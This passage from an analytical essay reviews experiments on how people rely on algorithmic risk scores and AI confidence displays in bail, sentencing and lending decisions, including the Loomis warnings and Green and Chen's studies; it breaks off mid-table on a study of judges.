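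The well-calibrated condition also supports Zhang and colleagues' explanation for their own result. Unaided people identified 65 percent of the photos correctly, so a gain of 12 points would take them to about 77 percent, above the AI's 70. The researchers had scripted the AI's mistakes, so these didn't have to fall on the photos that people found difficult. When people predict income or rearrest from a short profile, an algorithm's mistakes are more likely to fall on the cases they also find difficult.

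A model's confidence can also change people's confidence in their own answers. Li, Yang and colleagues (*As Confidence Aligns*, 2025) had 270 people predict incomes alone, then with an AI, then alone again, with 40 cases at each stage. Their self-confidence moved towards the AI's and stayed closer to it after the AI was gone. Feedback on each answer weakened the effect. This alignment makes it harder to decide whom to believe by comparing one's own confidence with the model's, since the two are no longer independent.

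People don't always defer to a confident model. In the lie-detection study *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people's judgments were furthest from the AI's when the AI was very confident, especially when it called a statement deceptive. Part of this gap could be arithmetic, because anyone who stays near the middle of a scale will be further from an extreme judgment than from a moderate one. But that wouldn't explain why the gap was larger for accusations. The study did not test predictions of reoffending, where a similar reluctance to accept confident accusations would matter.

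### Ranges, highlighted words and hedges

Marusich and colleagues tested uncertainty displays on three tasks, one using census incomes, one using student grades, and a lending task using the German Credit data, a standard set of 1,000 loan records. In their first experiment, 445 people saw no AI prediction, a yes-or-no prediction, or a prediction with its probability, and learned the right answer after each case. Adding the probability made people more accurate (p = 0.049). The test statistics imply that this gain was about a quarter as large as the gain from the prediction itself. The result is averaged over the three tasks, so it doesn't establish a benefit for loans in particular.

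The second experiment, with 600 people, compared a single probability with a range. To produce a range, Marusich and colleagues made 100 slightly altered copies of each record and ran them through the model. People who saw ranges were no more accurate than people who saw a single number (p = 0.60), and the style of the graphic made no difference either. The benefit therefore came from replacing a bare "yes" or "no" with a probability, which a risk score already provides.

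Even this benefit may not carry over to a working lender. Marusich and colleagues used the true outcomes to calibrate the uncertainty information and say that their method isn't meant for deployment. They mainly checked that the squared error was low when the model was right and high when it was wrong, which is nearly guaranteed because any probability on the correct side of 50 percent has a squared error below 0.25.

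Newer work deals mostly with language models, which can attach uncertainty to parts of an answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking the uncertainty of individual tokens (words and word fragments) made people agree with the AI more without helping them detect its errors. Marking uncertain relations within the answer led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches. They seem to have relied on the display instead of checking the answer.

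A model's output can also convey uncertainty in words such as "probably". *U-Lens* (2026) cites earlier findings that these words affect people's trust, reliance and performance. Such wording can be miscalibrated, as numbers can, and is harder to check because "probably" has no fixed value. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites evidence that language models hedge too little and inconsistently. In one 2023 study it cites, the models' stated confidence averaged 94 percent regardless of the quality of their explanations, though those models are now old.

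### Finding errors or moving reliance around

Calibrated confidence scores can make people look better at detecting errors even if they have noticed nothing in the files. Suppose a model gives half of its predictions 90 percent confidence and the other half 60 percent, and a reader accepts 80 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second. The reader will accept 64 percent of the correct predictions and 48 percent of the incorrect ones. The usual measure would count this 16-point difference as an ability to tell good advice from bad, but it comes entirely from the model's scores, because the reader accepts right and wrong predictions equally often when they have the same confidence.

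Whether that selectivity improves decisions depends on what the reviewer can do with a doubtful case. A model that makes 80 predictions with 90 percent confidence and 20 with 60 percent will get about 16 wrong, eight in each group. A reviewer with time to investigate only 20 files would pick about three of the wrong predictions by choosing at random, but eight by choosing the doubtful files. If a phone call or a missing document lets the reviewer decide 80 percent of those 20 correctly, the number of correct decisions rises from 12 to 16. A reviewer who has only the original file and is right 55 percent of the time would lower it to 11.

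Faulty risk scores are harder to catch using confidence scores, because the same bad input can distort both the prediction and its confidence. If a clerk's mistake raises a defendant's risk from 60 to 90 percent, the model's confidence rises by the same amount. A reviewer who starts with the least certain predictions would then reach that file later.

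## Warnings, payments and the cost of a mistake

Unlike a confidence score, which changes with each prediction, a written warning is usually the same in every file. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court required such a warning for COMPAS scores used at sentencing.

### The warning in State v. Loomis

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* concerned a man accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, which carried up to 17 years and six months in prison. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the score, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history. Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process, partly because the tool's maker would not reveal how it calculated the scores.

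The court let the sentence stand, but it ordered that any presentence report with a COMPAS score must give four cautions:

- The maker treats COMPAS as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs a person's characteristics.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- Some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately label minority offenders as high-risk.
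- Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

The court also reminded judges that the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders and cannot identify a particular high-risk individual. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must explain which other factors support the sentence. The court expected these cautions to help judges assess a score's accuracy and give it the right weight.

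All of these cautions describe the tool in general, so a judge can't use them to tell which scores to doubt. At most they can justify giving every score less weight, and that helps only if the tool is worse than the judge would otherwise assume. In the earlier example, a reader whose estimates are typically 20 points off sees scores that are typically 5 points off, and should give their own estimate 6 percent of the weight. If a warning persuades the reader that the scores are typically 15 points off, the reader should raise that weight to 36 percent.

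| | Typical error without the warning | Typical error with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Scores are really 15 points off | 14.2 points | 12.0 points |
| Scores are really 5 points off | 4.9 points | 7.9 points |

The second caution leaves a Wisconsin judge unable to tell which row applies, because nobody had measured how well COMPAS worked there.

The court also noted that Loomis could check the answers behind his score himself. His report listed 21 questions and answers, including one that gave him 12 previous arrests. A defendant who knows he has one previous arrest can catch a clerk's entry of 11 without understanding the algorithm.

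### Testing the warning on laypeople

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the court's solution in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They asked 878 laypeople in the United States, all with jury experience, to estimate how likely the defendants in 50 past cases were to reoffend and to decide whether to grant each defendant bail. The researchers knew the outcomes of these cases.

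| What Engel and Grgić-Hlača tried | Result |
|---|---|
| The court's warnings | Changed risk estimates and confidence, but not bail decisions |
| Warnings in plain language | Essentially the same |
| Added information about the low accuracy of machine predictions | Essentially the same |
| The court's warnings, with no first decision before the machine's prediction | No change in bail decisions |
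| More cases of violent crime | Essentially the same |
| Feedback and payment for accuracy | A small, weakly significant effect |
| Feedback, payment and strong graphical warnings | People followed the advice less, particularly when it was closer to the real outcome |

The ordinary warnings therefore did not make people reject wrong advice, or advice in general, when they decided on bail. They also did not help people identify the defendants who reoffended within two years. People's estimates changed but their decisions did not, much as in the 2021 experiment on the order of advice, where seeing the scores changed people's probability estimates far more often than their yes-or-no answers.

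The strongest version reduced reliance, but it made people reject right advice more readily than wrong advice. A general loss of trust could produce this pattern. Suppose a warning makes people halve the distance between every score and 50 percent. They will move 20 points away from a score of 10 percent and not at all from a score of 50 percent. If the scores are calibrated, the 10 percent score is closer to the outcome on average than the 50 percent score, so people will move furthest from the more informative advice. It is uncertain whether Engel and Grgić-Hlača's participants did this.

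It is also unclear how much the graphical warnings contributed. The effect of feedback and payment was weakly significant without the warnings and significant with them, but this does not establish a difference between the two versions. This was also the only clear effect on decisions, after several variations that had none.

The experiment is a fair test of whether warnings change laypeople's decisions, but a limited test of what the court intended, because the court was addressing judges at sentencing, who have other evidence about the defendant and must explain their reasons. As in most of the earlier experiments, advice was also judged by outcomes.

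### How a payment rule changes the best answer

Researchers who pay participants for accuracy want them to care about being right, as a judge presumably does. But different payment rules reward different answers, even from people who agree about the risk.

Suppose a participant thinks a defendant has a 40 percent risk of rearrest. The Brier reward pays the most on average if the participant answers 40 percent. If the experimenter instead pays a fixed amount for each correct yes-or-no answer, the participant should answer "no" whether they think the risk is 40 percent or 5 percent. Paying per correct answer rewards participants for picking the more likely outcome, but not for knowing how likely it is.

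When one kind of mistake costs more, the best decision rule changes too. A person should answer "yes" if the risk is above

threshold = cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

If missing a future offender and raising a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for flagging a defendant is a 50 percent risk. If missing an offender is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 20 percent. Two reviewers can agree that a defendant's risk is 30 percent and make opposite decisions because they weigh the two mistakes differently. Seeing a risk score may also change how heavily people weigh each mistake.

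A penalty doesn't shift the decision threshold if it is the same for both kinds of mistake. In Zhang and colleagues' census task, the 2-cent penalty raised the difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer to 7 cents, but participants could still expect to earn the most by choosing the likelier answer.

Bonuses for reaching a target have a different problem, which is that participants can lose the incentive before the task ends. Dressel and Farid's participants needed 33 correct answers out of 50 to earn theirs and could see their running accuracy, so they had no financial reason to keep trying after an 18th mistake or a 33rd correct answer.

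### Varying rewards and agreement

Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, tested whether people adjust to unequal rewards and whether they favour sources that seem similar to themselves (homophily). They recruited 862 Mechanical Turk workers and kept the 493 who passed the attention checks. Each participant estimated the risk that people sentenced in Pennsylvania would be rearrested within three years and gave a yes-or-no prediction. Participants then saw an algorithm's probability and prediction and could revise their answers.

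To vary agreement, the researchers built two models that were equally accurate, at about 66 percent, but sometimes made opposite predictions. The models disagreed on ten of the first 15 cases. The researchers switched between them so that the algorithm matched the participant's own answer in one, five or nine of those ten. They could still truthfully tell participants that the predictions came from a well-calibrated model. In half of the conditions, participants also saw the outcomes of the first 15 cases.

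Participants got no feedback on the next 15 cases but earned a bonus for each correct answer. Some participants earned twice as much for correctly predicting rearrest, some earned twice as much for correctly predicting no rearrest, and others earned the same for both. About 40 percent of the people described, or six in 15, had been rearrested. The table gives the best threshold under each payment rule and what a participant would earn by giving the same answer every time.

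| | Rearrest pays more | Equal pay | No rearrest pays more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct "yes" | 36 cents | 27 cents | 18 cents |
| Correct "no" | 18 cents | 27 cents | 36 cents |
| Answer "yes" if risk is above | 33 percent | 50 percent | 67 percent |
| Always "yes" earns | $2.16 | $1.62 | $1.08 |
| Always "no" earns | $1.62 | $2.43 | $3.24 |

Participants hardly responded to the payment rules. Before seeing the algorithm's advice, they predicted rearrest in 57 to 59 percent of cases under all three rules. Unequal rewards also didn't make them rely more on the algorithm. With about 160 people under each rule, the experiment would probably have detected a shift of 6 or 7 percentage points in the share of "yes" answers, if that share typically varied by about 20 points between people. Someone who followed the thresholds in the table would have shifted much further.

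Each case displayed the rewards and 90 percent of participants reported them correctly at the end, so ignorance of the rewards can't explain the result. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the amounts were too small to matter, although they had already raised them because a pilot on loan repayment found no effect. They also suggest that participants may not have realised that giving the same answer every time would probably pay more. Higher pay would address the first problem, but the second might require explaining to participants how the rewards should change their answers.

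Agreement had little effect on reliance either. Without feedback, people whose answers the algorithm had matched in five of the ten disputed cases switched to its later predictions 9 points more often than people it had matched only once, but the difference was not statistically significant. It was clearer in difficult cases, but matching nine answers did not increase reliance further. Agreement did make people more confident in themselves when they hadn't seen outcomes. Lu and Yin found their agreement heuristic in cases where people already felt sure, whereas this experiment manipulated agreement in cases where people tend to be unsure.

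The manipulation also made the algorithm that disagreed with participants slightly more accurate. Participants were right in only about 45 percent of the difficult cases, so an algorithm that contradicted nine of their ten answers would be right about 54 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for one that matched nine. Among people who saw outcomes, this difference could have partly offset the appeal of an algorithm that agreed with them.

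Outcome feedback had the clearest effect, reducing later agreement with the algorithm from 76 to 66 percent among people whose answers the algorithm had rarely matched. But the two models disagreed on most of the cases with feedback, and on those cases whichever model participants saw would be right only about half the time. People may have judged the algorithm reasonably, but from an unusually hard sample of cases.

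### The money at stake in the bail and lending tasks

Green and Chen paid participants up to $2 for accuracy, but under the Brier reward, careful judgment added less to their pay than that figure suggests. Misstating a defendant's risk by 20 points lowers the average reward by 0.04 out of a possible 1, so someone who did this for every defendant would lose 8 cents on average. That is about a third of a cent per defendant in the first bail experiment, which had 25 defendants, and a fifth of a cent per profile in Green and Chen's second study, which had 40 profiles.

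The payment gave participants little reason to try hard. At $10 an hour, roughly what Fogliato and colleagues' participants earned in 2022, ten seconds is worth nearly 3 cents. A worker who spent ten more seconds on a profile and removed a 20-point error would earn at most a tenth of that for the improvement. Many participants presumably tried hard anyway, out of interest or conscientiousness.

The cases were in the past, so nobody went to jail or lost a loan because of a participant's answer. In a real bail hearing, a 20-point error can lead a judge to jail someone who would have complied, or release someone who goes on to hurt another person. A refused borrower may lose the chance to buy a car or keep a business open. A salaried official doesn't suffer most of these harms either, so their personal stake in one case may also be small. But an official, unlike an online worker, is responsible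 for a real person and makes a decision that others may later examine.

### How other experiments pay participants

Payments vary so much between experiments that the results are harder to compare. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviews 97 papers on crowd workers who made decisions with AI help. The search for papers ended in November 2023.

| What the paper reported | Papers out of 97 |
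|---|---|
| Base pay | 83 |
| A bonus | 52 |
| Both base pay and a bonus | 47 |
| How payment might have affected the results | 12 |
| How the researchers explained payment to participants | 5 |
| Nothing about payment | 8 |

These counts leave 36 papers that reported only base pay, although the text gives 41. In those experiments, careless participants apparently earned as much as careful ones.

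Researchers usually didn't explain how they chose the payment amounts. Some paid for each correct answer, others for passing a target, and others for one randomly chosen task. A few bonuses differed from what participants had been led to expect. In one experiment, the researchers promised a $2 bonus for thorough work to at least the top half of participants, then paid it to everyone.

Kaur and colleagues found that 36 papers described using payments for a particular purpose, mostly to make an experiment more like real life. It is largely an assumption that bonuses do this, because few of the papers examined their effect.

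### Raising the stakes

Experiments that varied payment have had mixed results. Yin and colleagues varied the amount at stake in their speed-dating task and found no effect on trust in the model, though they limited this conclusion to the small range of stakes they had tried. Kaur and colleagues describe an experiment in which rewards did affect overreliance, but they caution that these experiments involved different tasks and measured different things.

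In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues compared three kinds of pay in a price-estimation task with nearly 1,500 participants. Some received a fixed amount, some earned more for better estimates, and others competed for a prize. Both kinds of performance pay made people put in more effort and rely more on the algorithm than fixed pay did.

As with explanations, relying more on an algorithm can improve people's estimates without making them better at finding its errors. Effort can improve error detection only if some of the scores are wrong, so a good test would combine higher stakes with a mix of sound and faulty scores.

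Accountability can also discourage people from correcting errors if they expect more blame for a failed override than for following a bad score. Suppose a reviewer gives a correct decision a value of 1 and an override that turns out badly an extra cost of *b*. The reviewer should override only if the probability that the algorithm's recommendation is wrong exceeds

(1 + *b*) ÷ (2 + *b*)

| Extra cost of a failed override | Certainty needed to override |
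|---|---|
| 0 | 50 percent |
| 1 | 67 percent |
| 3 | 80 percent |

A reviewer in the last row who is 70 percent sure that a recommendation is wrong will still follow it. The Loomis opinion discourages judges from simply following a score, because they must give independent reasons for a sentence even when it agrees with the score.

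## How a risk score changes the decision as well as the prediction

A risk score could change a reviewer's decision rule, or how they turn a perceived level of risk into a choice, as well as their estimate of the risk. For example, it might make risk seem more important than a defendant's liberty or a family's need for a loan. Supporters of risk scores usually assume that a score changes only the estimate, so that a judge applies the same standard as before to better information.

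### Sentences from 83 law students

Starr (2014), in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, tested this with 83 criminal law students. They recommended prison sentences for two fictional men who had each stolen $100,000 of jewellery and had almost no criminal record. One was a married executive who had stolen from his employer over a long period. The other was an unemployed 21-year-old who had grabbed the jewellery on impulse. Every student read these facts, and about half also read risk scores that rated the executive low-risk and the younger man moderate-to-high.

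| Longer sentence for | 43 students without scores | 40 students with scores |
|---|---|---|
| The executive | 17 | 8 |
| Neither | 13 | 9 |
| The younger man | 13 | 23 |

The scores lengthened the younger man's sentence relative to the executive's by about 20 months, which was a third of the average sentence. Starr took this to suggest that scores make people give more weight to preventing reoffending and less to other purposes of punishment.

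However, the scores may have changed only the students' estimates of risk. A student who had thought the two men equally likely to reoffend could have learned from the scores that the younger man was riskier, then sentenced both by the same principles as before. The students gave sentences but no risk estimates, so the results fit either explanation. Green and Chen (2021) raise this objection to both this study and a later study of 340 judges in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. In their own experiment, they try to separate the two effects.

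### Separate groups for predictions and decisions

In May 2020, 2,140 Mechanical Turk workers completed the experiment and passed its checks. Of these, 1,040 considered defendants awaiting trial, and 1,100 considered applications for government home-improvement loans. Both settings involve competing goals. A court has to protect defendants' liberty while trying to make sure they return and stay out of trouble, and government loans are meant to help people with low incomes but also to be repaid.

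The scores came from models much like those in Green and Chen's earlier experiments, with an AUC of 0.67 for bail and 0.69 for loans. Participants saw a percentage without any recommended decision.

In each setting, half the participants saw risk scores. In both halves, about a quarter were forecasters, who estimated the risk for 40 people. The rest were deciders, who chose whether to release or detain each of 30 defendants, or whether to approve or reject each of 30 applications. Everyone earned $3, and forecasters could earn up to $1 more for accuracy.

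Asking the same people for both predictions and decisions would have measured each person's perceived risk directly. But asking for a prediction would have drawn their attention to risk even if they saw no score, which could have hidden the effect Green and Chen were looking for.

Green and Chen therefore used the forecasters' average prediction for each person as the risk deciders perceived. If forecasters without a score put a defendant's risk at 40 percent on average, Green and Chen assumed that everyone who made a decision about that defendant without a score also perceived a 40 percent risk. For deciders who saw the score, they used the average from forecasters who had also seen it. Each average came from about 18 predictions and had a standard error of about 5 points.

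### The decision rule in numbers

Green and Chen estimated the decision rule with a logistic regression, which models the odds of a decision (its probability divided by the probability of the opposite decision):

log odds of detention or rejection = *a* + *b* × *r* + *s* × (*c* + *d* × *r*)

Here *r* is the perceived risk in units of 10 percentage points, and *s* is 1 if the participant saw a score and 0 otherwise. The regression also allows for some participants being harsher than others and for some defendants or applicants receiving harsher decisions than their perceived risk would suggest. If a score changed only predictions, *c* and *d* would both be zero.

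| | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, starting level without a score | −2.74 | −4.15 |
| *b*, effect of each 10 points of risk without a score | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| *c*, change in the starting level with a score | −1.14 | 0.74 |
| *d*, change in the effect of each 10 points with a score | 0.27 | 0.05, not significant |

For a loan applicant with a perceived risk of 30 percent, *r* is 3. Without a score, the log odds of rejection are −4.15 + 3 × 0.60 = −2.35, which is a probability of 8.7 percent. With a score, the log odds are −2.35 + 0.74 + 3 × 0.05 = −1.46, which is a probability of 18.8 percent. According to this model, participants who saw the score were more than twice as likely to reject an applicant at this level of perceived risk.

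| Perceived risk | Detained, no score | Detained, score shown | Rejected, no score | Rejected, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10.6 percent | 4.7 percent | 2.8 percent | 6.0 percent |
| 30 percent | 28.1 percent | 21.8 percent | 8.7 percent | 18.8 percent |
| 50 percent | 56.4 percent | 61.1 percent | 23.9 percent | 45.8 percent |
| 60 percent | 70.2 percent | 78.8 percent | 36.3 percent | 61.6 percent |

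In the bail task, the score made decisions more sensitive to perceived risk. Each extra 10 points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. Participants who saw the score detained fewer defendants with a perceived risk below about 42 percent and more of those above it.

In the loans task, the score made deciders more cautious, roughly doubling the odds of rejection at every level of risk. It hardly changed the effect of each extra 10 points of risk on those odds. The figures for high-risk applicants are less reliable, because 97 percent of the average predictions from forecasters with scores were below 46 percent.

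Green and Chen don't know why the two settings differed. They suggest that people may already think about risk when they consider bail, so the score amplified an existing concern, whereas in the loans task it may have introduced a concern that had been weaker.

### Observed and simulated effects

The best-known figures from this experiment come from simulations, in which loan rejections rose by 8.3 percentage points and the racial gap in detention rose by 1.9 points. In the experiment itself, the loan rejection rate was 22.1 percent without the score and 23.1 percent with it, a difference that chance could explain.

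This small change is surprising because the score lowered the forecasters' average estimate of default risk from 38.5 percent to 24.3 percent. If deciders had perceived the same drop in risk and kept their old rule, they would have rejected fewer applicants. To estimate how many fewer, Green and Chen fitted models of the participants' predictions and decisions, then applied them to more than 4,000 other defendants and a similar number of other applicants.

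| | Observed, no score | Observed, score shown | Simulated, only predictions change | Simulated, predictions and rule change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications rejected | 22.1 percent | 23.1 percent | 14.9 percent | 23.2 percent |
| Detention rate, black minus white defendants | 8.8 points | 10.4 points | 5.6 points | 7.5 points |

The 8.3-point rise is the difference between the two simulated rejection rates. It compares what happened with Green and Chen's estimate of what would have happened if the score had left the decision rule alone, a situation that no participant was in. The simulations produced p-values below 0.001, but these are not very informative because they ignore uncertainty in the fitted models. Green and Chen repeated the simulations 1,000 times to allow for chance in individual decisions, but used the same models each time.

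The new decision rule lowered simulated detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for black defendants, so the gap between them grew by 1.9 points. A rule that is more sensitive to risk can widen the gap even if deciders ignore race, because forecasters who saw the score put the average risk at 40.7 percent for black defendants and 35.7 percent for white ones. Under the fitted rules, a defendant with a perceived risk of 50 percent is 28 points more likely to be detained before trial than one at 30 percent if deciders don't see a score, and 39 points more likely if they do. But the simulation also let the score change how deciders responded directly to race, age and criminal record, so greater sensitivity to risk may not account for all of the increase in the gap.

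The observed change in the racial gap is also uncertain. Green and Chen report a rise from 8.8 to 10.4 points, but the average detention rates they give for each race imply a rise from 9.0 to only 9.6. The two calculations may weight defendants differently.

### Steeper decisions without a new rule

The average perceived risk of a defendant doesn't show how much people disagree. If a score makes their perceptions more alike, their decisions will follow that average more closely, even if each person keeps the same rule for turning perceived risk into a decision.

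Suppose that everyone detains a defendant when they estimate the risk at above 45 percent, and that the average estimate for one defendant is 60 percent. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 26 points, about 72 percent of people will detain the defendant. If a score reduces the standard deviation to 18 points without changing the average, about 80 percent will. For a defendant with an average estimate of 30 percent, the same reduction lowers the detention rate from about 28 to 20 percent.

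The next table compares this imaginary group with the rules that Green and Chen fitted to their bail data.

| Average perceived risk | Fixed rule, more disagreement | Fixed rule, less disagreement | Fitted rule, no score | Fitted rule, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 9 percent | 3 percent | 11 percent | 5 percent |
| 30 percent | 28 percent | 20 percent | 28 percent | 22 percent |
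| 50 percent | 58 percent | 61 percent | 56 percent | 61 percent |
| 60 percent | 72 percent | 80 percent | 70 percent | 79 percent |

A fixed rule with less disagreement therefore closely reproduces the bail result. The two standard deviations are hypothetical, but their average of 22 points matches the average that Green and Chen report across both conditions. Green and Chen don't give separate figures for forecasters with and without scores, so it is unknown whether the score reduced disagreement this much. The comparison is also rough, because the regression already allows for some people being consistently harsher than others, and real people don't all share one cutoff. Most participants in the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues had no fixed cutoff.

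A score would probably reduce disagreement somewhat. In Green and Chen's first bail experiment, about 41 percent of predictions by people who saw the score were identical to it. Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *(De)Noise*, tested the effect directly by having 643 people estimate apartment prices in New York. People who received machine advice gave more similar final estimates than people who only reviewed their own first answers. The child-protection study *Better Together?* includes a theoretical model in which the tool's only effect is to make workers' perceptions of risk less noisy. This model reproduces the trial's main findings, including less harm to children.

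In an appendix, Green and Chen consider four other explanations for their results:

- The score made people more confident in their estimates of risk.
- Forecasters and deciders perceived risk differently.
- The score added random variation to decisions.
- The score changed how people valued other considerations, such as the benefits of a loan.

These explanations do not include the possibility that people's perceptions became more alike. The closest is greater confidence, which could also make decisions depend more steeply on risk. Green and Chen reject the confidence explanation because participants who saw scores did not report more confidence, and because it would not explain the loans result. But people can agree more with one another without feeling more confident, and the bail and loans results may have different causes.

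Green and Chen also argue that greater confidence would have the same practical effect as a change of rule, because either would make perceived risk matter more to who goes to jail. Greater agreement would also have this effect, but it differs from a change of rule because deciders would be applying their existing standard more consistently, which is one thing supporters of risk scores hope for.

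### Caution in the loans task

Greater agreement about applicants' risk can't explain the loans result. Without a score, the fitted rule gives a 50 percent chance of rejection at a perceived risk of about 70 percent. Most applicants were far below that level, so greater agreement about them should have reduced rejections. With the score, the rule gives the same chance of rejection at a perceived risk of about 53 percent.

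Deciders may have become more cautious, as Green and Chen conclude, but forecasters and deciders may also have thought about risk on different scales. Only 15 percent of the applicants in the sample had defaulted, but forecasters who saw no score put the average risk at 38.5 percent. Forecasters could see from the score that they should use lower numbers, whereas deciders never had to give a number. Deciders may simply have rejected the applications that looked worst, about one in five, whether or not they saw a score. The rejection rate would then stay almost the same while the average prediction fell by 14 points, and the regression would show this as greater caution.

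The worked example fits this explanation. A perceived risk of 30 percent was below average among forecasters who saw no score but above average among those who saw one. Deciders who compared applicants with one another would therefore reject an applicant they saw as a 30 percent risk more often when shown a score, even if they were just as willing to take risks.

Green and Chen address a different version of this objection in their appendix. The score lowered forecasters' risk estimates for some applicants, but deciders who saw the score rejected almost half of these applicants more often than deciders who didn't. Green and Chen find it implausible that the score raised deciders' risk estimates for the same applicants. It need not have, because the higher rejection rates could have arisen by chance. Each applicant's rejection rate in each condition came from about 40 decisions, so the difference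 between the two rates would typically be off by about 9 percentage points. Even if the score had no overall effect on deciders, roughly half of the applicants would show an increase.

Under either explanation, a much lower and more accurate estimate of default risk did not lead to more loans. This finding is more secure because it is based on what participants did and doesn't depend on assumptions about how much risk they perceived.

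The bail responses seem stable, so the uncertainty is about how to interpret them. Green and Chen ran a trial of the bail task with 240 people in December 2019 and repeated it with 250 in May 2020. Detention rates for the same 100 defendants correlated at 0.97 between the two trials, and the decision rule did not change significantly. But repeating the same design would not show whether people had changed their standards. A future experiment could ask participants to estimate the risks after they had made all their decisions, so that the question could not influence those decisions. It could also report how much participants disagreed with one another, both with and without a score.

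### When the algorithm recommends a decision

Many real tools turn a score into advice, such as "release" or "deny". *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models how such advice could change what people want to do as well as what they believe. In the model, the recommendation becomes a default that people prefer not to depart from. For example, a judge might be reluctant to release a defendant labeled high-risk.

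A judge who considers a needless detention as bad as a release that goes wrong would detain defendants whose risk is above 50 percent. If a high-risk label makes a release that goes wrong twice as bad for the judge, perhaps because the judge expects to be blamed, the threshold falls to 33 percent. The judge might then detain a defendant with a 40 percent risk because of the label, although the estimate of the risk has not changed.

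McLaughlin and Spiess show that this makes people respond too strongly to recommendations, and that an algorithm which sometimes withholds its advice can lead to better decisions. Recommendations can also make people more lenient. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that judges in Kentucky set money bail less often after a new law recommended against it for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, although the risk predictions had not changed. Green and Chen's participants received no recommendation and faced no blame, so McLaughlin and Spiess's model doesn't explain their behaviour.

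### Influence without disagreement

A risk score can change a reviewer's decision even when it matches the reviewer's own estimate. Suppose a reviewer thinks an applicant has a 30 percent risk of default, then sees a score of 30 percent. The reviewer accepts the score, which may be sound. The influence ratio can't be calculated because the estimate and the score are the same. Yet under Green and Chen's fitted rule, seeing the score raises the reviewer's chance of rejecting the application from 8.7 to 18.8 percent.

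Measures of overreliance and underreliance would miss this change because they track whether people follow good and bad advice. Explaining the score or warning that it might be inaccurate would not fix the problem either, because the reviewer has not misjudged the risk.

Reviewers may not notice this change in themselves. Green and Chen asked deciders how a loan agent should divide 100 points among four considerations. Those who had seen scores gave the likelihood of repayment an average of 39 points, and those who hadn't gave it 41, a difference that was not significant. In both settings, deciders who had seen scores were also less supportive of basing decisions on risk. Green and Chen conclude that people did not recognise the score's effect on them. But if the score only made people agree more or changed the scale forecasters used, deciders may have been right that their priorities had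 not changed.

An agency could test for this kind of influence by calculating a score for every case and showing it to staff in a randomly chosen half. Comparing decisions in the two halves would show whether seeing the score changed who got a loan or went to jail, though the agency would need further evidence to find out why. Counting how often staff override the score would not detect this influence.

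## How far results from online workers carry over to professionals

Agency staff in such a trial would differ from the participants in nearly all of the experiments described so far. A judge or caseworker has training, a full file and years of experience with similar cases, and may have to answer for the decision. Participants in Green and Chen's 2021 experiment spent an average of 19 minutes in total on the tutorial, the surveys and 30 or 40 cases, which is less than 40 seconds per case. Some errors may be visible only to someone who knows what a normal case looks like and has time to check the file. If so, experiments that give laypeople short profiles would underestimate how often professionals catch those errors.

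Professionals aren't necessarily better at using advice, though. According to *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (2025), novices often depend heavily on AI, while experts tend to dismiss it even when this may make their decisions worse. Experts might therefore reject more scores, both faulty and sound. Online experiments also leave out the workplace. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) attributes Pennsylvania judges' failure to use a sentencing tool to organisational causes, such as how information reached them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns that studies of online workers give only a general picture of how people make decisions with AI.

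### Green and Chen's reply

Green and Chen accept that their results don't directly show how experts behave, but they give two reasons to expect similarities. First, professionals have many of the same biases as laypeople. Green and Chen cite studies in which judges showed cognitive and racial biases much as laypeople do, and others in which financial professionals were more prone than laypeople to loss aversion and to priming, where an earlier cue affects a later choice. Second, laypeople's racially biased responses to risk scores resemble what researchers have found in court data.

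The first reason makes it likely that scores influence professionals in undesirable ways, but it doesn't show that professionals miss the same errors as online workers. A judge prone to anchoring could still notice that the algorithm counted eleven prior arrests when the file lists one.

The experiments also match court data only partly. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, summarise research on Kentucky, where the racial gap in pretrial incarceration grew after courts adopted a risk tool. One cause was the harsher overrides for black defendants mentioned earlier, which resemble what Green and Chen saw in their participants. The other was that judges in whiter counties followed the tool more closely. An experiment can't reproduce this difference between counties if all its participants judge defendants from the same pool.

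Green and Chen's practical proposal is easier to defend. They want agencies to start with lay experiments, which are quick, large and tightly controlled, then test experts, and then study the tool in use. If laypeople had a problem using the tool, agencies would have reason to check whether professionals have it too before the tool affects anyone's liberty. But professionals with better information might catch errors that laypeople miss, so lay experiments can't settle whether oversight works.

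### Judges who read the same risk information differently

Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, randomly assigned 340 judges with sentencing experience to read one of four descriptions of a man convicted of a drug offence. The descriptions differed only in whether he was relatively poor or relatively affluent and whether they included risk information. Each judge then chose probation, jail or prison. The probabilities of jail or prison below come from passages of the article quoted in Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*.

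| | Poorer defendant | More affluent defendant |
|---|---|---|
| No risk information | 45.8 percent | 59.5 percent |
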